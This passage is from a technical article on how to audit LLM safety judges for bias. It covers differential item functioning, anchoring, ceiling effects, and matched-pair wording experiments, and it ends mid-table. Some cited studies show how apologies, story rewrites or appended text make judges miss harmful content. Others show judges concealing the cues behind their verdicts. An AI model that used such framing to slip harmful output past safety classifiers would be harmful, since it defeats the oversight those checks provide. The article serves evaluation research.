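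The IRT counterpart is the graded response model. It gives each item one discrimination value and a threshold for every boundary:

$$P(X_{ij} \ge s) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_{js})\big)$$

If θ is the safety of the answer, the threshold b_js is the value of θ at which the judge has a 50% chance of scoring item j at s or higher. The probability of a score of exactly 4 is the probability of at least 4 minus the probability of 5. DIF can appear in the discrimination value or in any of the thresholds, so the model can detect a shift in the threshold between 4 and 5 even when the others don't change.

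Briggs's tutorial in *Differential Item Functioning* describes lordif, an algorithm that combines ordinal logistic regression with an IRT estimate of the trait as the matching variable. It repeatedly refines that estimate as it identifies items with DIF, so that biased items have less influence on the matching.

The extra detail helps only if a judge gives scores in the middle of its scale. Zhang and colleagues decided against using the graded response model for their scores from GPT-5.2, because most scores fell in the extreme categories and using the model did not change the rankings. When nearly every answer gets a 1 or a 5, the thresholds in between are estimated from very few cases, and an apparent difference between groups at one of those thresholds may come from a handful of answers.

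## What the statistics assume and what they cannot detect

A DIF result always depends on the matching variable. The invented audit matched answers on people's labels, so it could show that the judge was stricter on dialect. Because labels are expensive, an analyst with a long rubric may instead match answers on the total number of criteria the judge flagged, much as exam testers match pupils on total score. But if the judge is biased, that total will be biased too.

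### A judge that is too strict on every criterion

Suppose a rubric has six yes-or-no criteria with equal thresholds, and the verdicts follow the Rasch model. Suppose also that writing an answer in dialect raises the log-odds of a flag by 0.7 on every criterion. A borderline answer in standard English has a 50% chance of a flag on each criterion and receives three flags on average. An equally harmful answer in dialect has a 67% chance on each and receives four on average.

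An analyst who matches answers on their total number of flags compares dialect answers with three flags to standard answers with three flags. The next table gives the flag rates among those answers, first for this judge and then for a judge that is too strict on only the first criterion.

| Criterion | Standard English | Dialect, all six criteria biased | Dialect, only the first biased |
|---|---|---|---|
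| First | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Each of the other five | 50% | 50% | 47% |

If all six criteria are biased against dialect answers by 0.7 logits, none shows differential item functioning (DIF) at any total score. The judge gives a dialect answer the same pattern of verdicts as a standard answer that is 0.7 logits more harmful, so the analyst matches the dialect answer with more harmful standard answers and wrongly concludes that the judge treats both groups alike.

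If only one criterion is biased, the analyst finds it, but the other five then look biased in the opposite direction. The flags on each of these answers have to add up to three. If the first criterion is flagged on 67% of answers, the other five share the remaining 2.33 flags per answer, so each is flagged on about 47% instead of 50%. That difference is only about 0.13 logits, but with several thousand answers per group it would be statistically significant, and the analyst would report five fair criteria as lenient towards dialect.

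### The anchor problem

We can write the log-odds of a flag on a dialect answer as θ − b + d, where θ is the answer's harmfulness and d is the judge's extra strictness toward dialect on the given criterion. Adding any constant to all six values of d and subtracting it from the θ of every dialect answer leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so the verdicts determine only how the biases differ from one another. If three criteria look 0.7 logits stricter on dialect than the other three, the judge might be too strict on the first three, too lenient on the others, or partly both.

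To fix the scale, the analyst needs an anchor, a criterion whose d is known to be zero. But finding a fair criterion requires a fair scale. Testers have developed several ways around this circularity.

Iterative purification starts with every item in the matching total, drops the items that show DIF, recalculates the total from the rest and repeats. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) used three such rounds to find benchmark questions that worked alike for different families of language models. Purification works when few items are biased or when their biases roughly cancel. Suppose instead that the judge is 0.7 logits too strict on four of the six criteria. If the analyst starts by setting the average gap to zero, the four biased criteria look 0.23 logits too strict and the two fair ones look 0.47 too lenient. Because the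 fair ones stand out more, purification will probably drop them first. The remaining four agree with each other, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the judge is 0.7 logits too lenient on the two fair criteria.

Anchor selection means choosing a small set of items that seem most alike across groups. Dhar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both did this for their multilingual data. In 2015, Julia Kopf, Achim Zeileis and Carolin Strobl compared the existing selection rules with three new ones on simulated exams and found that the choice of anchor strongly affects the results. These rules assume that the items with similar gaps are the fair ones, but in the example above, the four biased criteria have the most similar gaps.

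Peter Halpin's robust scaling method doesn't require choosing anchors and treats biased criteria as outliers. A simple version uses the median gap between the groups across criteria as the zero point. If one criterion out of six is biased, the median gap is zero and the method recovers the 0.7 exactly. If four are biased, the median gap equals the bias, so the method needs more than half of the criteria to be fair.

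These approaches all assume that most questions are unbiased. This is often reasonable for an exam, whose questions were written and reviewed one by one. It is harder to defend for a judge that reads a dialect poorly, because the same misreading could affect its answers to every question in the rubric.

Labels from outside the judge avoid this circularity. If people have rated the harm of each answer, the 0.7 logits show up on all six criteria. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a small number of labels to link judges' scores to people's and provides formal tests for gaps between them. Using outside labels assumes that they are equally accurate for both groups and still apply to the answers being judged. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested the second assumption on coding agents. Correcting a judge with error rates measured on an older version of the agent made the comparison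 between versions worse in 59 of 60 cases.

Even answers of known quality need to be checked before they can serve as anchors, which fix the scale of a statistical model. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) used answers known to be right or wrong as anchors in a model of six judges. The model's convergence diagnostics, which check that the software has settled on stable estimates, looked good. But the judges gave known-correct answers a 4 or a 5 only 73.3% of the time when they weren't shown the correct answer, compared with 97.5% when they were.

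A panel of other language models is a cheaper substitute for people, but it can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. If every judge is 0.7 logits too strict on dialect, the analyst will conclude that none of them is biased. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares each of its three judges with the other two, acknowledges this limit. Such biases do occur. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language-model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

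### What a judge's own comparisons can't identify

Some analysts try to do without anchors altogether. They add the suspected feature to a statistical model of the judge's verdicts and let the software estimate its effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that for a judge that compares answers in pairs, the verdicts contain no information about that effect. Their main example is a preference for elaborate answers. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

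$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Adding an amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves all the predicted verdicts the same, because the changes cancel. This is the anchor problem with elaboration in place of dialect. If an elaborate answer beats a terse one by one logit, it may be one logit better, or it may be no better and the judge may add one logit for elaboration. The position preference κ does not have this problem because the judge sees each pair in both orders.

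Collecting more data doesn't help to estimate c. The researchers fixed c at a range of values, re-estimated the answers' quality each time and checked how much the fit changed. In 48 sets of answers, the change was zero when rounded to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

The software still returns a number because a Bayesian model starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible. Here the prior in effect assumes that quality and elaboration are uncorrelated, so the model treats any part of apparent quality that correlates with elaboration as bias. This works when elaboration adds no quality. In a benchmark built that way, Llama-3.1-8B identified 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. On SummEval, a set of news summaries in which people tended to rate longer ones higher, the correction lowered the share of top items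 found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

The size of the preference also varied between the fifteen judges. Most of the stronger models already found all five of the best answers, so they needed no correction. The correction lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's share from 93% to 87%.

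Xu and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether to apply a correction. The analyst obtains a few trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. For each number of labels, they simulated 6,000 such decisions on 60 sets of answers. With five labels, the test approved a harmful correction twice. With ten or more it never did, although 60 independent sets are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 6%. The test is also cautious, and with 40 labels it approved the correction in only 59% of the sets where the preference for elaboration was spurious. Its results also depend on who supplies the labels, since using a stronger judge with the same preference for elaboration would tend to lead the test to reject a needed correction.

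A paired design restores identification. The researchers wrote each answer twice, once tersely and once with added elaboration, and modelled both versions as having the same quality. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels out and the verdict depends only on c and κ. The researchers collected 20,880 verdicts from four judges. These again held no information about c when the model gave each version its own quality. They did hold information about c when the two versions shared a quality, and in a second experiment that information grew as the researchers added answers.

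An audit for dialect bias could use the same design by writing each answer in both dialects. The analyst must then assume that the two versions are equally harmful, which people can at least check by reading them. Without such pairs or trusted labels, the prior determines how much of the gap counts as bias, and someone who reports a "debiased" safety score may mistake it for a measure of safety.

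### Scores at the end of the scale

Audits often test whether a change affects one group more than another. A common method, difference in differences, subtracts the change in one group's average score from the change in the other's. It assumes the judge always has room to raise or lower a score, which isn't true near either end of a 1-to-5 scale.

Suppose 5 is the safest score, and adding a safety warning raises the judge's underlying assessment of any answer by one point. Half of the standard answers start at 2 and half at 3. The dialect answers are mostly refusals, so half start at 4 and half at 5.

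| | Without the warning | With the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Dialect, underlying assessment | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Dialect, recorded score | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |

Dialect answers already scored at the maximum of 5 can't go any higher, so the recorded change for the dialect group is half as large as for the other group. The difference in differences is therefore −0.5 points, even though the judge treated the two groups identically.

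Converting the scores to "safe" and "unsafe" can make things worse, because the direction of the supposed bias then depends on the cut-off. If a 4 or a 5 counts as safe, the warning raises the safe share by 50 percentage points for standard answers and leaves it unchanged for dialect answers, all of which were already safe. If only a 5 counts, the warning raises the safe share by 50 percentage points for dialect answers and leaves it unchanged for standard ones. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) makes the general point that each cut-off gives an estimate of a different quantity, so there are as many quantities as boundaries between categories.

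Judges cluster their scores at the ends of their scales. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, a language-model grader gave the maximum score to 68% of the documents for one task. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, shows how a judge's use of the bottom of the scale can affect results. It repeated its comparisons of treatment and control conversations using a second judge that rarely gave the lowest score, 0. The average for control conversations rose from 0.289 to 1.207, and the number of negative effects rose from 1 to 8 out of 24. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed, so the paper kept the ranking as its main claim and treated the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

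Scores can also bunch in the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models avoided extreme ratings. If ratings near the ends are harder to reach than those in the middle, the same change in harm will move one group's scores more than the other's, even if few answers get a 1 or a 5.

One remedy for ceiling effects is a Tobit model, which treats a recorded 5 as "5 or more" and estimates the average on the underlying scale. The standard version assumes the underlying scores follow a bell curve. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a Tobit model to check for ceiling effects in a survey of people's attitudes and found no evidence of them. For yes-or-no outcomes and unordered categories, *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (2025) recommends logit models. These handle rates that flatten out near 0% or 100%,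 but they can't recover a gap when every answer in a cell has the same verdict.

A simpler check is whether the effect remains among answers whose scores had room to move. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studied how showing a judge an earlier score affects the score it gives, did this for a downward shift. Away from the ceiling, the shift still averaged 0.227 points, so the ceiling couldn't fully explain it. In the invented audit, the only dialect answers with a full point of room started at 4, and all of them rose by the full point. An analyst who skipped this check would wrongly conclude that the judge gives dialect answers half as much credit for the same warning.

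### Criteria scored in one call

Most IRT models assume local independence, which means that among equally harmful answers, the verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict the verdict on another. A judge that scores all six criteria in one response can easily violate this assumption. If it mistakes a piece of slang for a threat, it may flag violence, harassment and several other criteria at once. The model will then estimate that the answer is extremely harmful, and no single criterion will show DIF.

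*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between scores on criteria that are meant to be distinct when language models judged Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Some of this correlation could be real, since good answers tend to be good in several ways, but there is little evidence that the judges assessed each criterion separately.

Shared errors can also make a judge look more reliable. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct marks were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it got 4.72% of the marks wrong. Zhu calculated the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of how consistently the items in a test rank the responses. The correct marks gave a coefficient of 0.523. Independent errors at the same rates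 would have lowered it to about 0.470, but the judge's actual marks gave 0.522 because its errors clustered within questions and answers.

If the errors in six verdicts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.7 independent verdicts would. An analyst who treats the six as independent will report standard errors just over half the correct size, and may mistake a chance difference between groups for bias.

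### Errors in the matching variable

Human labels don't have to be biased to mislead. Ordinary random mistakes are enough if one group's answers are more harmful on average. Suppose 20% of standard answers and 60% of dialect answers are truly harmful, and people mislabel 10% of answers in each group, whether harmful or harmless. The judge is fair. It flags 90% of truly harmful answers and 5% of truly harmless ones in both groups, and its mistakes are unrelated to people's. After matching on the labels, the analyst finds this:

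| Label given by people | Standard English, flagged | Dialect, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64% | 84% |
| Harmless | 7% | 17% |

Few standard answers are harmful, so 31% of those labelled harmful are harmless answers that people mislabelled, compared with 7% in the dialect group. The fair judge correctly passes most of these mislabelled answers, which lowers its flag rate more for standard answers than for dialect answers. Among answers labelled harmless, the dialect group contains more harmful answers that people missed, and catching them raises the judge's flag rate more for that group.

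The odds of a flag are about 3.0 times as high for dialect answers in the first row and 2.6 times as high in the second. With enough answers, this fair judge would be rated ETS class C, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it is severely biased against dialect. The apparent bias disappears if the two groups of answers are equally harmful on average, which is one reason to balance the groups before an audit. It also shrinks when several people label each answer.

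### Different kinds of harm in one total

Matching answers by total score also assumes that the rubric measures one thing. Suppose three of the six criteria concern violence and three concern dangerous medical advice. An answer with three violence flags can then be matched with one that has three medical flags. If users of the dialect ask more medical questions, the matched dialect answers will have more medical flags and fewer violence flags than the standard ones. All six criteria will show DIF even if every verdict is correct, and the analyst may conclude that the judge is biased against dialect speakers when it assesses medical advice.

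Adding more hidden traits, or dimensions, to the model reduces the problem. Zheng and Yang used the number of dimensions that best predicted held-out answers, which was between 8 and 128 for the five benchmarks they studied. They caution that they can't show this removes every difference in ability. With enough dimensions, the model might also adjust for a judge's bias as if it were one more trait of the answers.

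### Repeated runs of the same judge

It is cheap to run a judge 20 times on the same 50 answers, and tempting to treat the result as 1,000 observations. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies how many questions and judges a benchmark needs, gives a formula for the error variance of a system's score:

$$\text{error variance} = \frac{V_1}{I} + \frac{V_2}{J} + \frac{V_3}{I J} + \frac{V_4}{I J R}$$

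I, J and R are the numbers of items, judges and repeat runs. V₁ reflects systems doing unusually well or badly on particular items, V₂ reflects judges favouring particular systems, and V₃ reflects combinations of the two. V₄ is noise between runs, and only its term shrinks with more runs.

Suppose the four variance terms for one judge and 50 items are 0.02, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Going from one run to 20 cuts their total from 0.08 to 0.0705, so the standard error falls by about 6%. Someone who treated the runs as independent respondents would expect it to fall by 78%, and would mistake one judge's consistent quirk for a precise finding about judges in general. Zhu similarly argues that agreement between repeated runs measures only the randomness of generation, and that learning about the judge requires correct labels or several wordings of its instructions.

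Many audits change the patient or user described in a case and count how often the verdict flips, but a model can also flip when nothing changes. *Instability Floors* (2026), on medical agents, therefore recommends running every condition several times to measure how often this happens. Its estimates for one action were 13.6% from four cases and 8.7% from sixteen. If 10% of verdicts flipped after a change of group, an auditor might report widespread bias when the model would have flipped as often anyway. The paper adds that a gap below this noise level is uninformative, so it isn't evidence that the model is fair.

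### Why DIF is not a verdict on the judge

Even when all the assumptions hold, DIF doesn't show why the verdicts differ. The group label also captures other differences between the groups' answers, such as length, topic and tone. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, the grader's scores correlated at 0.65 with word count on one of the tasks. If a safety judge also gave longer answers higher scores, and dialect answers tended to be shorter, the dialect answers would score lower than equally safe standard-language answers even if the dialect itself had no effect. Training the judge on more dialect text would then not close the gap.

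An experiment that holds the answer fixed can separate such causes. Guerra and colleagues had a language model answer questions after reading other people's opinions, then asked judges to score the same final answer with and without those opinions in view. Some judges exaggerated the effect of the opinions and others understated it.

Whether a difference is unfair depends on what the policy says should count. A judge that marks down jargon only for patients with low literacy may show DIF and still be applying its policy correctly. Zheng and Yang state that a large value on their DIF measure does not mean that a question is unfair. When they rescored models on the half of the questions with the least DIF, between 31% and 47% of closely matched pairs from different families swapped places on four of the five benchmarks, more than with random selections of the same size. But no family gained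 consistently across the benchmarks.

Small DIF can still be harmful. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a case in which a new version of a system truly passes 65% of tests, two points more than the old one. If the judge recognises three percentage points fewer of the new version's good outputs, the measured change is −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a decline. If that recognition rate fell from 90% to 87%, the DIF would be about 0.7 on the delta scale, which ETS classes as negligible.

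## Experiments that change only the wording

Most of the problems with matching arise because the two groups contain different answers. An experimenter can avoid them by presenting each answer in two versions, called a matched pair, such as plain prose and a story. The same design can test changes of dialect, named group or the framing of a medical question, but the simplest experiments change only the style.

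### How an answer becomes its own match

Matched pairs need no matching variable because the two versions are equally harmful, whatever that level of harm is. In the Mantel-Haenszel method, each pair becomes its own level, with one reference answer and one focal answer. Pairs that get the same verdict twice drop out of both sums, which leaves

$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{n_R}{n_F}$$

Here n_R is the number of pairs where the judge flags only the reference version, and n_F is the number where it flags only the focal version.

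Suppose a judge reads 400 answers, each as plain prose (the reference version) and as a story (the focal version). It gives both versions of 360 answers the same verdict, flags only the prose version of 30, and flags only the story version of 10. The flip rate, or share of changed verdicts, is 40 out of 400, or 10%. The odds ratio is 30/10, or 3, so the judge is more lenient towards stories. The significance test simplifies to McNemar's test, which gives (|30 − 10| − 1)² / (30 + 10), or about 9.0, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

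Some of those 40 verdicts might have changed anyway, because judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. If 3% of verdicts change on a rerun of the unaltered text, the new style accounts for only about 7 of the 10 percentage points. Random changes go in both directions about equally, so they raise the flip rate but pull the odds ratio towards 1.

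The noise can be substantial. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine recent models on 14 judging tasks, including safety and toxicity. In separate tests, it repeated the same request, added a random string to the instructions, and reversed the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over the three tests, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. The study chose texts on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates may be lower on ordinary texts.

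The baseline also depends on how many runs the experimenter compares. If a judge flags an answer with probability p, two runs give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), but three runs fail to be unanimous with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times as high. The fair baseline is the disagreement rate between two runs, because a flip is a difference between two verdicts.

The design works only if the rewritten answer is as harmful as the original, and rewriting can easily change that. A shorter version of medical advice might lose its warning, and a more confident version of bad financial advice might do more damage. *Jagged Judges* left paraphrases out of its noise tests because they can subtly change meaning. Other experimenters add a fixed sentence and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, or ask people to relabel the rewritten answers.

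### Apologies, longer wording and stories

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from five model families. They took answers from a safety dataset and made copies that began with an apology saying the chatbot could not respond, followed by the full original answer. They then asked each judge which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, because both versions contained the same answer.

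The paper reports that apologies can skew a judge's preferences "by up to 98%", and its detailed results give 97 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most affected judge. These scores are net win rates, the share of comparisons that the apologetic copy won minus the share that it lost, so 97 could mean 97% wins and 3% ties. The judge only had to say which of two copies, identical except for the apology, was safer. The score therefore doesn't mean that an apology turned 97% of "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, and a judge that failed to call a tie had little besides the apology on which to base its choice.

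In a more realistic test, the researchers compared answers from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's answers, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They also ran both tests with wordier versions of the answers, which a language model wrote without adding information. In the table, positive numbers mean the judge favoured the altered version.

| Judge | Apology, near-identical copies | Apology, two models' answers | Longer wording, near-identical copies | Longer wording, two models' answers |
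|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 |

The apology effect is much smaller when the answers really differ, but at 15 points it can still change which of two models looks safer. Longer wording barely mattered in the realistic test. Earlier studies had found that judges prefer long answers, but the long answers in those studies may also have contained more information.

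A judge's rate of agreement with human annotators did not reliably predict how much the apology would affect it. The apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus, which agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time, tied for the lowest rate. Llama 3 70B had the highest rate, at 71%, but strongly favoured apologies.

The researchers also tried juries of models that decide by majority vote. The best one had three members, Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because two of them had opposite preferences about answer order. It was less sensitive than most individual judges, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. Two of its three members favoured apologies when judging alone, with scores of 46 and 66, so the vote could not cancel that bias.

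Eiras and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their 100 test answers as bullet points, news reports and stories. People's labels for the new versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewrites had almost certainly preserved the harm. The largest change was in the HarmBench classifier's missed-harm rate, which rose from 0.12 to 0.36 (from 6 misses to 18) when the answers were rewritten as stories.

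The other judges reacted differently. ShieldGemma's missed-harm rate on stories rose from 50% to 70%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly less harm, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A developer therefore could not have corrected for style by adjusting every judge in the same way.

Both studies date from 2025 and tested models that are now old, so their numbers are weak evidence about current judges. Some newer models are much less sensitive to answer order. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's realistic test, reversing the order of the answers moved win rates by up to 29 points. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the order of answers in two general benchmarks, and GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 1.5% and 0.9% of the pairs. The measures differ, and the newer tests were not mainly about safety, but GPT-6 had little preference for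 the first or second answer.

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a more recent safety experiment, added fixed text before or after 600 unchanged answers and compared the verdicts of eight judges. Most judges hardly reacted. GPT-4o-mini had the worst result, with one addition turning 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, compared with a noise level of 0.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, which was below its own noise level. DeepSeek-Chat changed up to 3.5%, but it disagreed with itself on 4.8% of the unaltered answers, so the researchers drew no conclusion about its sensitivity to style.

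The researchers also reran the altered answers. GPT-4o-mini's three verdicts on the same text differed for 10% of the answers with the most effective addition, so a baseline from the original text alone would have understated the noise. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of the effect was still systematic.

### Six judges, six criteria

These experiments mostly used overtly harmful content. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared such content with advice and decisions in regulated fields such as finance, where harm is less clear-cut. A typical question asks the model to assess someone's creditworthiness from a detailed profile.

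The researchers used 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and related topics. GPT-4o-mini answered them all. Google Translate then turned the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. For the advice answers only, GPT-4o-mini also wrote ten variations of each:

- a stronger and a more cautious endorsement
- a more formal and a more conversational tone
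- the verdict at the start and at the end
- an implicit and an explicit evaluation
- a shorter and a longer version

Six judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether each answer was safe, was helpful, refused the request, explained its decision, gave enough warnings, and handled cultural details well. The next table shows how consistently each judge answered the safety question across the variations of the advice answers.

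| Judge | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Command A | 98.4% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the judge assigned the same mix of labels at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

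A judge's verdicts on two versions of the same answers can agree 98% of the time and still have an alpha near zero. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers in two versions and marks 10 unsafe in each version, with no answer marked unsafe in both. It marks the other 980 safe both times, so raw agreement is 98%. But a judge that marked a random 1% of answers unsafe each time would also reach about 98%, because nearly all its verdicts would be "safe". Alpha is therefore about −0.01. If a judge marked half the answers unsafe in each version and had the same 98% agreement, alpha would be about 0.96.

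Alpha can therefore be low even when most verdicts are stable. In the example, only 2% of verdicts change, but no "unsafe" verdict stays the same after the rewrite, and a safety filter exists to produce those verdicts. Conversely, a judge can be perfectly consistent because it never flags anything. GPT-4o-mini marked every advice answer safe in all six languages, which gave it 100% agreement and left alpha undefined.

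The comparison between topics depends on the measure. Across translations, four of the six judges had higher raw agreement on the safety of advice than on the safety of answers about violence. Alpha, however, was higher for violence in all five judges for which the researchers could calculate it for both topics, which supports their conclusion that judges are more reliable on overt harm.

The judges also disagreed with each other about advice. Their raw agreement on safety was between 74% and 79%, depending on the language. Alpha was slightly below zero in every language, compared with 0.42 to 0.61 for violence. Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the English answers unsafe on the grounds that such advice is unsafe for a language model to give. The instructions did list advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could have negative consequences,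 as a possible reason to call an answer unsafe, so Claude may have interpreted the policy differently from the other judges.

The study is weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone. A stronger endorsement of a loan applicant isn't clearly as safe as a cautious one, and a version limited to two sentences may lose its caveats. People did not thoroughly check the rewrites, and the researchers neither measured how often verdicts changed on identical text nor set the temperature to zero. Some of the inconsistency could therefore be noise or a correct response to a changed answer. The published figures for agreement between judges on advice are also identical for French and Farsi on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.

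### Cues that judges use but don't mention

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's explanations reveal these biases. Six models, all now fairly old, chose the better of two texts and gave a reason. The researchers added a label to each text, such as a note dating it to 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two stories 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled as the recent one than when the labels were reversed. It never mentioned the dates in its reasons. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points when judging answers to factual questions, also without mentioning the dates. Both figures are net differences, so if some verdicts moved towards the text labelled as older, the total share that changed was higher.

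A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed Claude's preference for recent stories and overestimated the effect of ethnicity on Qwen's choices. These experiments measured quality rather than safety, but the same check would be easy to run on a safety judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a related set of tests that track changes in both the rankings and the explanations.

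### Rewording the judge's instructions

The experiments so far change the answer or the information attached to it, but a judge's scores can also depend on the wording of its own instructions. This is a different fault because it can change every group's scores without making the judge treat any group's writing differently.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of what AI agents had done and asked whether the agents had followed a safety policy. They then reworded or rearranged the policy, for example by moving the exceptions into a section at the start, and three annotators certified that the meaning had not changed. For four small, cheap models, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise level. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond noise.

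A judge that ignored its policy would pass this test. The researchers therefore also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. This switch changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The paper concludes that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but these figures suggest that the meaningful changes had a much larger effect.

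Alloula and colleagues are more pessimistic about whether judges follow a new policy. Their 13 judges were unlikely to change their evaluations when the definition of safety departed from what the models had previously learned. The two results may be compatible, because Weng and colleagues made the same rules stricter or looser, which probably conflicts less with a model's training than a new definition of safety does.

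Clearer instructions can also reduce a judge's sensitivity to the wording of the text it grades. Zhou and colleagues tried a second prompt that instructed GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content. With this prompt, the addition that had reversed 19.9% of the judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts reversed 1.7%. The original prompt had already included an instruction to grade content rather than tone, so the improvement depended on how the instruction was worded.

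Even the numbers on a rating scale can matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. If s is the score on the reversed scale, 6 − s converts it back, and a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result either way. The researchers subtracted the agreement between the two directions from the agreement between two identical runs:

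$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

On a set of news summaries, reversing the scale lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement by about 17 percentage points, from 97.7% across identical runs to 80.8% between the two scale directions. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the baseline from identical runs, the two models would have looked about equally good, and an auditor would have mistaken GPT-5.4's noise for sensitivity to the scale.

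Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the loss exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations. Most of the tasks concerned general quality, but in the benchmark that separated abilities, safety was the second most affected. Averaging the scores from both directions slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. However, it doubles the number of runs, and some of the gain may come simply from averaging two of them.

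Many wording choices make little difference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences using four scales and three levels of detail in the instructions. With all ratings converted to a common 1-to-7 range, changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by 0.19 points on average. Most of this came from a scale running from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the toxicity range. Without that scale, the figure was 0.07 points, so a developer can avoid the largest effect by choosing a different one.

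### Which way verdicts move, and whether they were right

If a judge's flip rate is clearly above its noise level and the rewritten answers are as harmful as the originals, the judge violates measurement invariance for that style. This can also produce differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of people whose answers tend to differ in style.

But a flip rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved or which of them were correct. Suppose three judges each read 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, once in prose and once as stories, and each judge changes 40 verdicts between the two versions.

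| Judge | Changes on harmful answers | Changes on harmless answers | Odds ratio | Effect of the story version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 from unsafe to safe | None | No finite value | Missed-harm rate rises by 20 points |
| B | 20 from unsafe to safe | 20 from safe to unsafe | 1 | Both error rates rise by 10 points |
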